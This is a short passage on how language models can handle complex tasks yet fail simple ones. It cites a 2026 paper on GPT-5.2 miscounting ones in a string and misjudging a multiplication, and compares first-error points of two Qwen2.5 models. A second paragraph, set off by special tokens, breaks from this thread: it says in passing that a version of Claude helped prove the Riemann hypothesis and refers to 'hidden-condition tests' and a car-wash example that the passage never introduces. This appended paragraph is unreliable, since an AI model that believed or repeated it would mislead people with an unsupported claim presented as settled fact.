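A model can do complex tasks and still make simple errors. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 could write complex code to simulate fluids but made a mistake when asked whether the string 11000 contains an even or odd number of ones. It also got $127 \times 82$ wrong. The paper also measured how large the numbers in a multiplication could get before a model made its first error. Qwen2.5 3B was more accurate overall than Qwen2.5 1.5B (79.3% against 75.9%), but it made its first error with numbers above 15, compared with above 20 for the smaller model.

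GPT-5.2 is old by the standards of late 2026, and the hidden-condition tests used models available in July. None of these studies tested the version of Claude that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, so they can't show that it would tell someone who wants to wash their car to walk to the car wash.
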